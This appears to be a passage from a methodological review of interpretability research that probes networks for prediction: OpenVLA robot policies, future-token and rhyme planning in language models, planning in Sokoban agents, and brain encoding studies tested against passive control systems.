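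The evidence is mixed on how well OpenVLA's activations reveal the movement. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* found directions inside such policies that correspond to speed and direction of movement, and used them to steer OpenVLA and another policy, π0. But *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that linear probes separate action-relevant features poorly in OpenVLA, though they work well in the related policy π0.5.

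Two of Molinari and colleagues' results also count against this explanation. The layers closest to the output did worse than the middle ones, though we would expect them to do best if the chosen movement were behind the gain. The gap was also smaller in the versions fine-tuned on LIBERO, though we would expect it to be larger because those versions should choose movements more like those in the recordings. Neither result is decisive, because the movement takes shape at the end of the sequence, so averaging over many positions dilutes it, and fine-tuning may also have changed the embeddings. I still think the instruction and the lost image detail are the more likely explanations, but a baseline that includes the movement would be easy to run and would test this directly.

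### The statistics

The split sensibly uses the first 70% of the steps for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing, so the validation data separate the test data from the training data. If the steps are ordered across the episodes of a suite, the test set contains about 15 episodes, nearly all unseen. If the episodes are also ordered by task, some of the test tasks may be new to the probe, which would make the scores more impressive. Splitting each episode chronologically would be a much weaker test, because the probe would have been trained on the beginning of every test episode.

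For the significance test, Molinari and colleagues shuffled the targets 100 times for each of the 123 probes with a positive R². With shuffled targets, no probe showed any predictive ability, so all 123 tests succeeded. With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value for a single probe is 1/101, or about 0.0099, yet the paper gives an overall p-value below 0.0001. The lower figure probably comes from pooling all 12,300 shuffles across the probes, which gives a minimum of 1/12,301, or about 0.00008.

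Pooling is invalid because the 12,300 shuffles are not independent attempts at one test. The probes share episodes, and many differ only in layer or horizon. If each shuffle applied to all probes at once, 100 shuffles could give an overall p-value of 0.0099 at best. Under Holm's method, at least 2,459 shuffles would be needed for any of the 123 probes to be significant.

Testing only the probes with a positive R² is a flaw in principle, but it has little effect here. All 123 results would be significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method with up to 621 probes in total, including those with a negative R². There are only 128 probes, from four suites, four horizons, four layers and two kinds of probe.

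Shuffling single time steps also makes the test too lenient, especially at the longer horizons. A test that shuffled whole episodes would most likely still reject chance at those horizons, because a probe with no real relation to its target would be very unlikely to reach an R² above 0.5 on later episodes.

In their conclusion, Molinari and colleagues cite a p-value below 0.0001 for the claim that the activations contain more predictive information than the embeddings. But the permutation tests compare the activations with shuffled targets, not with the embeddings, so they rule out only chance. A probe on the embeddings could pass the same tests.

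The comparison with the embeddings depends on the error bars. An average test set has about 2,500 steps, so the study's rule gives blocks of about 13 steps, less than half the longest horizon. In the random-walk example with the same horizon, blocks of this length produce intervals about 70% as wide as they should be, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 83% of the time. The reported standard deviations of the test scores are at most 0.018, so an R² of 0.5 would still be well above zero after a correction, but a small gap between activations and embeddings might not be statistically significant.

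The comparison also favours the activations because it uses the best of four layers but only one embedding. Suppose the experimenter picks the best probe by test score, and all the probes are equally good with independent errors. The best of the eight activation probes (two kinds on each of four layers) then scores 1.42 standard errors above the true value on average, and the best of the two embedding probes scores 0.56 standard errors above it. With a standard error of 0.026, this gives the activations an advantage of about 0.02. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real advantage would be smaller, and choosing the layer on the validation data would remove it.

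The linear probe scored higher than the shallow network in 42 of 48 cases, significantly so in 13 at the 5% level, and the shallow network never scored significantly higher. Molinari and colleagues see this as some evidence that OpenVLA represents changes linearly. A weakness of this comparison is that the shallow network's first layer has more than 33 million weights, while each suite has only about 12,000 training steps. They acknowledge that the small data set may have put the shallow network at a disadvantage.

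### Runs that would decide the rest

The study shows that a linear probe on OpenVLA's activations can predict changes in the image embedding on later data, considerably better than persistence does. It is still an open question whether OpenVLA itself forecasts these changes. The later probing studies of OpenVLA by Mahato and Ren and by Zhang, Nie and colleagues probed for failure and task progress instead, so they are not replications of this result.

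The answer matters in practice because Molinari and colleagues propose to use such probes as a safety check. Before the robot moves, a probe would predict the change in the scene, and a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into interpretable features, would translate the prediction into a readable form for an operator, who could veto the movement. They have not trained the autoencoder yet. If the probe only combines the scene with the chosen movement, the operator would see the probe's forecast rather than the policy's. That forecast could still be useful, but it would not show what the policy had taken into account. A monitor also has to avoid false alarms, and Mahato and Ren found that a probe that separates failures well in hindsight can still raise false alarms in operation.

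Four additional runs would answer most of the open questions.

1. **Conditional probing.** The partial R² at each horizon, with the embedding as the baseline and an interval from resampling whole episodes, shows how much the activations add after regression to the mean.
2. **A fuller baseline.** The experimenter adds the instruction, the average change at that step of the task, the separate image patches and the movement that OpenVLA chose. Adding them one at a time shows which of them accounts for the gain.
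3. **A randomised language model.** The image encoders keep their trained weights, while the layers of Llama 2 get random ones. Kim and colleagues report a speed of about six images per second on a consumer graphics card, so running all 66,931 frames would take a little over three hours.
4. **Exchanged episodes.** The residual test from the previous section, with the fuller baseline and the same exchange for all probes, replaces the shuffling of single steps. Kim and colleagues kept 1,693 successful demonstrations from LIBERO, so there are enough episodes for a much larger test set than 15 per suite.

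If the gain disappears once the baseline includes the instruction and the movement, the activations beat the embedding only because they contain more of the input and the policy's decision. If the gain persists but is just as large with random weights, it comes from information that any network with this architecture would pass on. If it persists and requires the trained weights, that would mean OpenVLA has learned to compute something about the consequences of its movements, which is close to what Molinari and colleagues claim. To find out whether the policy uses this information, they would have to alter the activations and observe the robot, which they note they can't currently do because they average over patches.

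## Probing for future words and moves

Researchers have also probed language models for the words they are about to write, and game-playing agents for the moves they are about to make. These targets are discrete, unlike OpenVLA's scene changes, so they need a different score and different baselines.

### Scores and baselines for discrete targets

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out samples for which the probe's most probable answer is right. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, so some studies report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct token is among the probe's five most probable ones. Cross-entropy, the log loss from the definition of usable information, also takes the probe's confidence into account:

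$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

Here $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability the probe gives the correct token in sample $i$. If the correct token is "York" and the probe gives it 90% instead of 50%, the probe's accuracy stays the same, but its loss on that sample falls from 1 bit to 0.15 bits.

The persistence forecast is useless for text because a word rarely follows itself. The unigram baseline, which predicts each token according to its overall frequency, replaces the long-run mean. The bigram baseline uses counts of word pairs to predict a token from an earlier one, so it is a simple forecast from the present state. For a game, the present state is the visible board, and the natural baseline is a probe trained on the board itself.

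The experimenter also has to decide whether the probe should predict what comes next in the original text or what the model itself generates. Most of the studies below use the model's output. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable token, the prompt completely determines that output.

### What one activation vector tells about later words

The language model GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". Its activations at the word "in" must encode "New", because that is the model's next output. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single activation vector at that position also encodes later tokens, such as "York" and "City", up to three tokens beyond the next one.

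Future Lens trained linear probes on each of GPT-J's 28 layers to predict later tokens from a single hidden vector. It also tried a more powerful method, which copied the vector into a run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt and let the model continue from there. The best version replaced the prompt's words with ten vectors trained to bring out the later tokens.

The trained prompt predicted the token after the next one correctly more than 48% of the time at its best layer, where the linear probes reached about 25%. The bigram baseline was right 20.1% of the time. For names that span several tokens, the trained prompt's accuracy was 44%, 42% and 37% at one, two and three tokens beyond the next.

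These figures come from favourable conditions. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they counted an answer as right if it matched GPT-J's own output. In the copying method, GPT-J received the intermediate tokens, so it already had "New" when it predicted "York". With an untrained generic prompt, GPT-J had the same advantage but was right only about 20% of the time, so the intermediate token alone doesn't explain the result. But the trained prompt may have made GPT-J better at completing short phrases. Repeating the test with the same prompt and intermediate tokens, but a vector from an unrelated text, would show how much the original vector adds.

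The score also depends on how predictable the text is. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, applied linear probes to Llama 2 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to write answers that people rate highly. The probes predicted later tokens more accurately for the retrained model. But that model also writes more predictable text, giving its most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the original. The original model's activations also predicted the retrained model's text better than the retrained model's activations predicted the original's. The higher score therefore doesn't prove that the retrained model plans more, since regularities in language can also raise it.

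### Preparation or by-product

A language model might encode later words because it computes information for predicting them later, or because the features that help predict the next word also help predict later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call these explanations pre-caching and breadcrumbs in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. The two are hard to distinguish by probing a trained model, so the researchers changed how the model is trained.

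In ordinary training, an error on a later word also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, because later positions read the earlier activations. Wu and colleagues blocked this path in what they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but it isn't trained to make them useful for later words. If pre-caching (computing information in advance for later words) improves prediction, the myopic model should predict text worse than an ordinary one.

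They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch in both ways. The ordinary model had a cross-entropy of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a version that couldn't read earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model thus kept 94% of the ordinary model's advantage over the version without context. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there is little context, and did worse later.

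Wu and colleagues also trained a model only to predict the next token, giving it the ordinary model's past activations. Its cross-entropy was 3.26, so the ordinary model seems to give up very little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones.

In GPT-2, most of the information about later words is probably a by-product of predicting the next word. In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. However, Wu and colleagues started the Pythia runs from models already trained the ordinary way, so part of the gap may reflect how hard it is to adapt such a model to myopic training.

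### Measuring the planning horizon

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead a model's computation reaches. They did not use a probe, because a probe may learn the task by itself. Their method has three steps.

1. A separate network compresses the activations that the model computes while reading the prompt into one of a limited number of codes.
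2. Another such network compresses the model's last-layer activation at a later token, which determines what the model writes next.
3. The number of times each pair of codes occurs together gives an estimate of their mutual information.

They divide each result by the largest value in the same comparison. They interpret only relative trends, because the absolute values depend on the compression.

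In an artificial language with mostly local grammar rules, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value at ten tokens ahead. When the model instead had to find a path through a network of numbered points, given a list of the connections, the mutual information stayed high for later points on the path. On short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, which would fit a strategy of working backwards from the goal.

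This doesn't show that the model has worked out the path in advance, because activations at later tokens can also draw on the prompt. The information the two codes share may therefore be about the list of connections rather than a plan. The measure has the same weakness as a probe with a raw target.

A comparison within the same prompt is more convincing. Each puzzle had two correct paths and a dead end that shared no intermediate points. When the model answered with one correct path, the prompt code had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the other correct path as with the dead end. On longer puzzles, the ratio was only 1.45. If the prompt code merely copied the list, it should not contain so much more information about the correct path, so the model seems to compute something about which paths lead to the goal.

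### Finding the rhyme before the line

Rhyming couplets are a useful test in ordinary language because the end of the first line limits how the second can end. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied them in three families of language models (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

They started with general text as a negative control. They trained linear probes to predict the token the model would write a given number of steps later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than the unigram baseline at any layer of the three models shown.

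The main experiment used 1,200 couplets generated by another language model. The second lines were removed, and each model being tested wrote its own. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The probe's target would then be "night", and its input would be the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The rhyming word came eight tokens later on average, but the probes predicted it far better than they predicted tokens at the same distance in general text.

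Probes at the line break also beat probes at the first word of the new line, although that word is closer to the rhyme. This gap grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 for the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the confidence intervals included zero for models with up to 8 billion parameters, but the gap was clearly positive for the largest models. Each figure comes from the layer with the largest gap, which makes the gaps look somewhat larger than they are.

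General text is an insufficient control here because it has no rhyme scheme. Anyone who knows that the first line ends in "fright" has a good chance of guessing "night" without knowing what the model has planned. Ma and Rui also scored how often the probe's answer rhymed, but a vector that encodes only the sound of "fright" could do well on that score. They warn that the representation at the line break may passively copy the rhyme word from the position before it. A probe that receives only the rhyme word would be a suitable baseline.

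### Decodable and used

A good probe score shows that the rhyme can be decoded at the line break, but the model may not use it there. Ma and Rui tested whether it does by activation patching, in which the experimenter runs a model on two inputs and copies an activation from the first run into the same place in the second. If the second run's output shifts towards the first's, later computation can use the information in that activation.

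For example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and replaced one activation with the corresponding one from a line ending in "fear". They measured how often the second line rhymed with "fear", which they call the corrupt-rhyme rate. They did this for five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching activations at the line break gave a corrupt-rhyme rate of 0.63 at the best layer (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). In every other model, the effect at the line break was close to zero. The table shows the rates from patching all layers at one position, which avoids having to pick the best layer.

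| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B clearly encode the coming rhyme at the line break, but changing the activations there hardly affects what they write. They take the rhyme from the word itself instead. A probe alone would have suggested that all of these models plan at the line break.

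Ma and Rui correctly bootstrap over prompt pairs to compute the interval for Gemma-3-27B, but five pairs are very few for a bootstrap, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. The difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is still hard to explain by chance, and a second method supports it. Using ten rhyme groups and far more prompts, Ma and Rui added the average difference between two groups to the activations. This changed the rhyme in 85 to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40 in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect at the line break in the other two large models.

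They also traced how the information reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching five attention heads, which copy information between positions, was enough to produce a corrupt-rhyme rate of 57%, while patching five random heads had no effect.

A failed patch doesn't prove that the information at the line break is unused. The rhyme word is still in its original place, so a model that reads both positions might follow the rhyme word when they conflict. A successful patch can also mislead, as Ma and Rui acknowledge, because a model may respond to an inserted activation that it would normally ignore. In Gemma-3-27B, however, patching the rhyme word stops working at around layer 30, where patching the line break starts to work. We would expect this if the later layers normally read the rhyme from the line break.

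### Future moves in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. It can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable, and thinking ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed a network that learned the game from rewards and has no built-in simulator for trying out moves. The network has a memory arranged like the board, with 32 activations per square in each of its three layers. It updates this memory three times before each move.

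For each square, one linear probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". Because the agent never enters most squares or pushes boxes off them, a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the five possible predictions. Each F1 score combines how often the probe is right when it makes that prediction with the share of true cases it finds. A probe that always predicts "never" can't have a macro F1 above 0.2, because it scores zero on the four directions.

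Probes on the memory did much better than probes on the visible board, even on levels that were not in the training data. But the board probes in the main test saw at most a three-by-three area, while a square's activations can contain information from all over the board, such as where the nearest target is. The result shows that the network combines information relevant to its future moves, but a small network that sees the whole board would be a fairer baseline.

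Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses this information. They built levels with a short and a long route, and added the probes' direction vectors to the agent's memory to make it take the long one. This worked in 90 to 99% of cases for the agent's own route, depending on the layer, and in 56 to 81% for the route of a box. Random vectors of similar size worked in 28 to 34% and 4 to 32%, respectively. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so the results are less precise than they would be with 200 independent designs.

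Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a similar network. They used difficult standard levels and changed the memory at a single square. The table compares how well each probe predicted the future with how often changing the memory affected the agent as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score (out of 100) | Interventions that worked |
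|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| The next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| The next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The next box and the agent's direction can be decoded almost as well as the direction of a box, but changing them has far less effect. This is possibly because the network plans mainly in terms of boxes and works out the agent's steps from that plan.

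Bush and colleagues succeeded in redirecting the agent, but under different conditions. They changed several squares along a route, repeated the change at every step, and used levels where the alternative route also worked. On a difficult level, a different move often ruins the solution, and the other squares still encode the old plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this contradiction may disrupt the network. When they counted a box intervention as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the success rate rose from 49.3% to 82.5%. How much the network appears to use a piece of information therefore depends on the intervention as well as the network.

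### When the input already determines the answer

A sceptic could object that all these probes detect the cause of a future word or move rather than a plan, because the first line determines the rhyme and the Sokoban level largely determines the solution.

The question is whether the network has already computed the future output from the input. Testing for information beyond the whole input can't answer this, because the data processing inequality rules out such information for every network. Conditional probing and control tasks help check that the probe isn't doing the computation itself, but there are also more direct ways to test whether the network has done it.

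One approach is to choose a target that the probe can't compute from the input. Wu and colleagues did this with a small transformer that receives a random number $x_n$ at each step. Its correct output is sometimes $x_n$ and sometimes the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers. The sine of the current number is useless for the current output, and its correlation with the number itself is practically zero, so a linear probe can't compute the sine from the number. Yet probes found the sine in the first layer's activations. The network computed it in advance even when the sum was needed at only 1% of steps, so that about 90% of the sines were never used. Myopic training largely prevented the network from learning the task. This is clear evidence of pre-caching, although in a task designed to require it.

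Another way is to keep the input fixed and give the network more time. When Bush and colleagues made the Sokoban agent stand still for five steps, the probes predicted the agent's later moves better even though the board hadn't changed, which would not happen if the network held only a copy of the board. The agent also needed more time for problems that required looking further ahead. In levels where a tempting first push blocked a corridor, it needed no extra steps to solve at least half of them when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three extra steps when it was 14 squares long.

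Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent sometimes takes this time on its own by walking in a circle before it pushes a box. At the start of these circles, the probe for box directions had an F1 score of 51, compared with 68 at matched moments without circling, but its score then improved faster. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. Both groups conclude that the network forms a plan, but Bush and colleagues interpret the process as a search that extends and evaluates routes, while Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares the values of alternative plans.

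The rhyme experiments answer the objection less well so far. Patching shows that Gemma-3-27B uses its representation at the line break to choose a rhyme, but that representation might store only the sound that the next line has to match. An experimenter could test for a plan by collecting many first lines that end in the same word, such as "fright", and training a probe on the line break to predict whether the model will choose "night", "light" or "sight". Shuffling these choices among the lines would give the chance level. The topic of the first line also influences the choice, so the baseline would have to include the words of that line. If the line break predicted the choice better than this baseline, it would contain more than the sound of the rhyme.

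## Apparent prediction in systems that cannot predict

The tests described so far require the experimenter to model how the future depends on the present, and any dependence that the model misses can look like prediction. Another test avoids this requirement by repeating the analysis on a system that encodes the same input but can't predict, such as a sound recording. If the supposed sign of prediction appears there too, it isn't specific to prediction. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system a passive control system and uses it to challenge an influential result about the brain.

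### Brain activity before a word

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the brain predicts the next word while a person listens to a story. Nine epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,100 words.

The analysis reverses the usual direction of a probe. A linear regression uses a word's embedding to predict the activity at one electrode at a fixed time before or after the word begins. Each combination of electrode and time has its own regression, scored by the correlation between predicted and real activity for held-out words. The main embeddings came from GloVe, which gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it.

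At 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere, the average score was above chance from 800 milliseconds before the word began. With embeddings from GPT-2, this lead grew to 4 seconds, but the longer lead is weak evidence because GPT-2's embedding of a word also encodes the words before it. The early encoding was also stronger for predictable words. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain constantly predicts upcoming words, activating a representation of each word in advance (pre-activation).

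### The same signs in word vectors and sound

Neighbouring words are statistically dependent, so "Holmes" makes it likely that the previous word was "Sherlock". The embedding of "Holmes" can therefore predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the brain only responds to what it has heard.

Suppose that each embedding and each brain response is a single number. Let $x_0$ be the current word, $x_{-1}$ the previous word and $y_{-1}$ the response to the previous word. If $x_0$ has no linear relation to this response beyond what $x_{-1}$ explains, then

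$$\text{corr}(x_0, y_{-1}) = \text{corr}(x_0, x_{-1}) \times \text{corr}(x_{-1}, y_{-1}).$$

If the two correlations on the right are 0.3 and 0.15, the early score is 0.045, which is small but easy to detect with tens of thousands of words. If predictable words correlate more strongly with their predecessors, they also get a higher early score, so both signs of prediction can appear in a system that cannot predict.

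Schönmann and colleagues first replicated both signs with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields around the head. Three people each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. A word counted as predictable if GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, ranked it as the most probable next word. In the period before word onset in which the difference was significant, the three listeners' scores were 17%, 25% and 46% higher for predictable words, though the correlations differed by only 0.004, 0.006 and 0.011. Even random vectors, which encode only which word it is, gave early scores above chance.

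They then replaced the brain activity at each moment with the vector of the word being spoken, and used later words to predict earlier vectors. In another version, they replaced the brain activity with the word's average loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. They also ran both controls on a second MEG data set and on Goldstein and colleagues' podcast.

| Recording | Words per listener | Early encoding in brain, word vectors and sound | Stronger for predictable words: brain | Stronger for predictable words: GloVe vectors | Stronger for predictable words: sound |
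|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobook, 3 listeners | 85,719 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four stories, 27 listeners | 7,745 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Podcast, 9 patients | 5,136 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the predictability effect is missing from both the brain and the sound. The stories used computer-generated speech that the experimenters had altered to weaken the acoustic links between neighbouring words. Schönmann and colleagues take this match as a sign that dependencies in the stimulus drive the result in the brain. However, the data set also has less than a tenth as many words per listener, and its acoustic features were poorer because they included the silences between words. These differences could also explain the missing effects, and one data set isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

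### Why the corrections fail

Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated that neighbouring words might explain their result. In one control, they removed information about the previous word from each embedding. In another, they used random vectors and removed repeated word pairs. The early encoding survived both controls, and they took this as support for prediction. Schönmann and colleagues applied similar corrections to the passive systems.

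**Removing repeated pairs**, by keeping only the first occurrence of each pair of neighbouring words, reduced the audiobook from 85,719 words to 43,670. The early encoding of the MEG signal became weaker but remained significant, while the results for word vectors and sound hardly changed. Random vectors still predicted the earlier sound in all three recordings. This is possible without repeated pairs because different pairs can share a pattern. For example, "the" often follows a short, unstressed word such as "in", "on" or "of", so the vector for "the" can predict a quiet sound before it.

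Residualising is more thorough. Schönmann and colleagues subtracted from each word's embedding whatever a linear regression could predict from the previous word's embedding, as with a residual target. After this correction, later word vectors no longer predicted earlier ones, but the residual vectors still predicted the earlier sound better than chance. The predictability effect also remained in the sound of the audiobook and the podcast.

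Schönmann and colleagues explain that residualising removes only one description of the previous word. The residual vector still identifies the current word, and the sound still contains the dependencies of the language, so a new regression can relearn the link between the two.

For example, three equally common words could have the one-number embeddings −1, 0 and 1. The words at −1 and 1 are loud, and the word at 0 is quiet. A loud word is followed by a word with the embedding 1, and the quiet word by one with the embedding 0. A linear regression of each embedding on the one before it has a slope of zero, because −1 and 1 lead to the same next word. Residualising therefore subtracts only the average, and a check within the embeddings detects no remaining dependence. Yet the next word's residual perfectly predicts whether the previous word was loud.

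A better forecast would solve this in principle, but the audiobook has far too little data to estimate one well. The forecast would be the average embedding that follows each particular word, and subtracting it would leave a residual uncorrelated with anything that depends only on the previous word. But the audiobook's 85,719 words form 43,670 different pairs, so each pair occurs only about twice on average. Even accurate averages would not account for the effect of words further back.

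Pronunciation can also create apparent prediction. Speakers begin to shape their mouths for the next sound before finishing the current one, so the end of a word can contain information about the next word that the current word's identity does not. Sound can therefore have predictive information relative to a transcript, even though a sound wave does not predict anything. A brain that only encoded the sound would also have this predictive information.

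### Does the early activity resemble the later response?

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, agree that the early encoding doesn't show pre-activation, but they don't think that similarity between neighbouring embeddings explains it. They used the same audiobook recordings and the podcast recordings. The early encoding remained largely unchanged after they removed the influence of the eight previous words from each embedding, and it also persisted after they removed repeated pairs. However, early encoding also persists after similar corrections in the results for sound, which weakens their argument.

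Azizpour and colleagues also ran tests that don't depend on removing every link between words. If the brain activates a word's representation in advance, a regression trained on the response after the word should also work on the activity before it. They trained one on activity about 300 milliseconds after word onset, when encoding is strongest, and tested it at other times. It worked only in a narrow window just before onset, which could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the early encoding. When they removed everything in the early activity that the later activity linearly explained, this overlap disappeared, but the early encoding stayed largely intact.

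They also ran conditional probing in reverse, testing whether adding the next word's embedding to the current word's improved the prediction of brain activity. The improvement began only about 250 milliseconds after the current word's onset. Words came every 230 to 240 milliseconds, so by then the listener was already hearing the next word. Adding earlier words, by contrast, helped immediately.

Goldstein and colleagues had reported the opposite in a similar comparison. Before a word began, its random vector improved on a model that used only the previous word's random vector. That baseline is weaker than a GPT-2 embedding, which covers many earlier words. But Azizpour and colleagues found that their result also held with GloVe vectors, so the strength of the baseline may not explain the disagreement.

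A reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* objected that a prediction doesn't have to use the same neural code as the response to the word. The brain might represent a set of probable meanings in advance, then convert them into another form when the word arrives. Azizpour and colleagues accept that the failed transfer rules out only an early copy of the later response. They argue that the added embeddings cover other codes too, since any code linearly related to the embedding should have improved the prediction. This argument is reasonable, but another reviewer noted that significance tests were largely missing. Without them, it is hard to know how small an improvement the analysis could have detected.

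The strongest evidence for prediction comes from words that GPT-2 guessed wrongly. Goldstein and colleagues found that, before such a word began, brain activity matched GPT-2's wrong guess better than the word that actually followed. After onset, the activity matched the word that the patients heard. We would expect this early match from a brain that predicts. But GPT-2 computes its guess from the preceding words, so the guess may be more closely related to them than the actual word is. A passive system could then show the same early match. Schönmann and colleagues tested the two original signs of prediction but not this one, and an obvious next step would be to run this test on the sound of the podcast.

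### What would count as prediction in the brain

One of Schönmann and colleagues' reviewers asked whether prediction just means sensitivity to dependencies between words. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a spectrogram, a plot of a sound's frequencies over time, contains the same dependencies without predicting anything. A brain that predicts would presumably use these dependencies, but an early score alone can't show whether the brain or the regression used them.

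Another reviewer suggested removing the acoustic features from the brain data and testing what remains. Schönmann and colleagues answer that they chose sound as an example of a passive system, not because they think it is the specific cause of the early encoding. The brain also encodes grammar and meaning, which have their own dependencies. Schönmann and colleagues propose instead that early encoding should count as evidence for prediction only if it exceeds the early encoding in a passive system. The podcast result fails this standard because the podcast's sound gives higher early correlations than Goldstein and colleagues reported for the brain.

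However, this comparison puts the brain at a disadvantage because brain recordings are noisy and acoustic features are not. A brain that predicts could still have the lower correlation. Schönmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem for MEG. Dividing the early score by the score after word onset would help, because in the formula above noise in the recording lowers both scores by the same factor. But the ratio can also mislead. In one of the three audiobook listeners, the early score was higher than the later one, which does not mean that this person predicts words without processing them.

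Experimenters could also select words whose early sound doesn't depend on what follows, or use less natural speech with weaker links between words. In a commentary in *Language Models*, Antonello (2026) argues that encoding studies, like probes, find only correlations and that claims about mechanisms need causal experiments.

### Passive controls for artificial networks

The same reasoning applies when a probe predicts the future from a network's activations, because swapping the input and output of a regression doesn't remove the dependence between them. A more flexible probe can worsen the problem by finding subtler dependencies.

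Static word vectors are a convenient passive system to compare with language models. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used them to repeat published probing studies of present properties. One of those studies had probed Llama-2 for the coordinates of places and historical figures' years of death. Probes on the averaged static vectors of the words in each name reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with up to 0.91 for Llama-2. Vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people with the same name, matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on year of death.

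Static vectors also classified twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming them. They ranked a story with the right emotion above one with another emotion 84 to 88% of the time. Avoiding the emotion word therefore doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. Barenholtz regards these scores as a minimum for what word associations can achieve, since each word has only one vector and averaging the vectors ignores word order.

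For robots and games, the system that cannot predict can be the raw pixels, an untrained network, or a network trained only on still images, which has never seen what happens next. The experimenter should repeat the complete analysis on it, not just compare one score. In OpenVLA, for example, the R² for changes in the scene rose with the horizon. If probes on the pixels show a similar rise, the shape of the curve is no evidence of an internal world model, even if the scores on OpenVLA are higher.

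A passive system that encodes little of the input may not show a sign of prediction that one that encodes more would show. For instance, the sound of the computer-generated stories had no predictability effect, but the word vectors for the same stories did. A negative result in one control therefore doesn't prove that a measure is specific to prediction.

A positive result has a limit too, which Bayes' rule makes clear:

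$$\frac{P(\text{predicts} \mid \text{sign})}{P(\text{passive} \mid \text{sign})} = \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{predicts})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{passive})} \times \frac{P(\text{predicts})}{P(\text{passive})}$$

If the sign is almost certain to appear in both kinds of system, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and seeing the sign barely changes the odds in either direction. Schönmann and colleagues therefore don't claim that the brain fails to predict, and they point to other evidence that it does predict, such as the effect of a word's predictability on reading times.

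The Sokoban agent from the previous section seems to plan, although a passive control does nearly as well on one measure. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from all the activations in a layer's memory. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the agent's observation of the board. The probes for individual squares, and the interventions based on them, suggest that the agent does look ahead, though the action probes alone give little sign of it. Bush and colleagues explain that the agent's plan consists of paths across the board, and it is usually unclear which of them the agent will follow, so a probe can't simply read off the action for a given time step.
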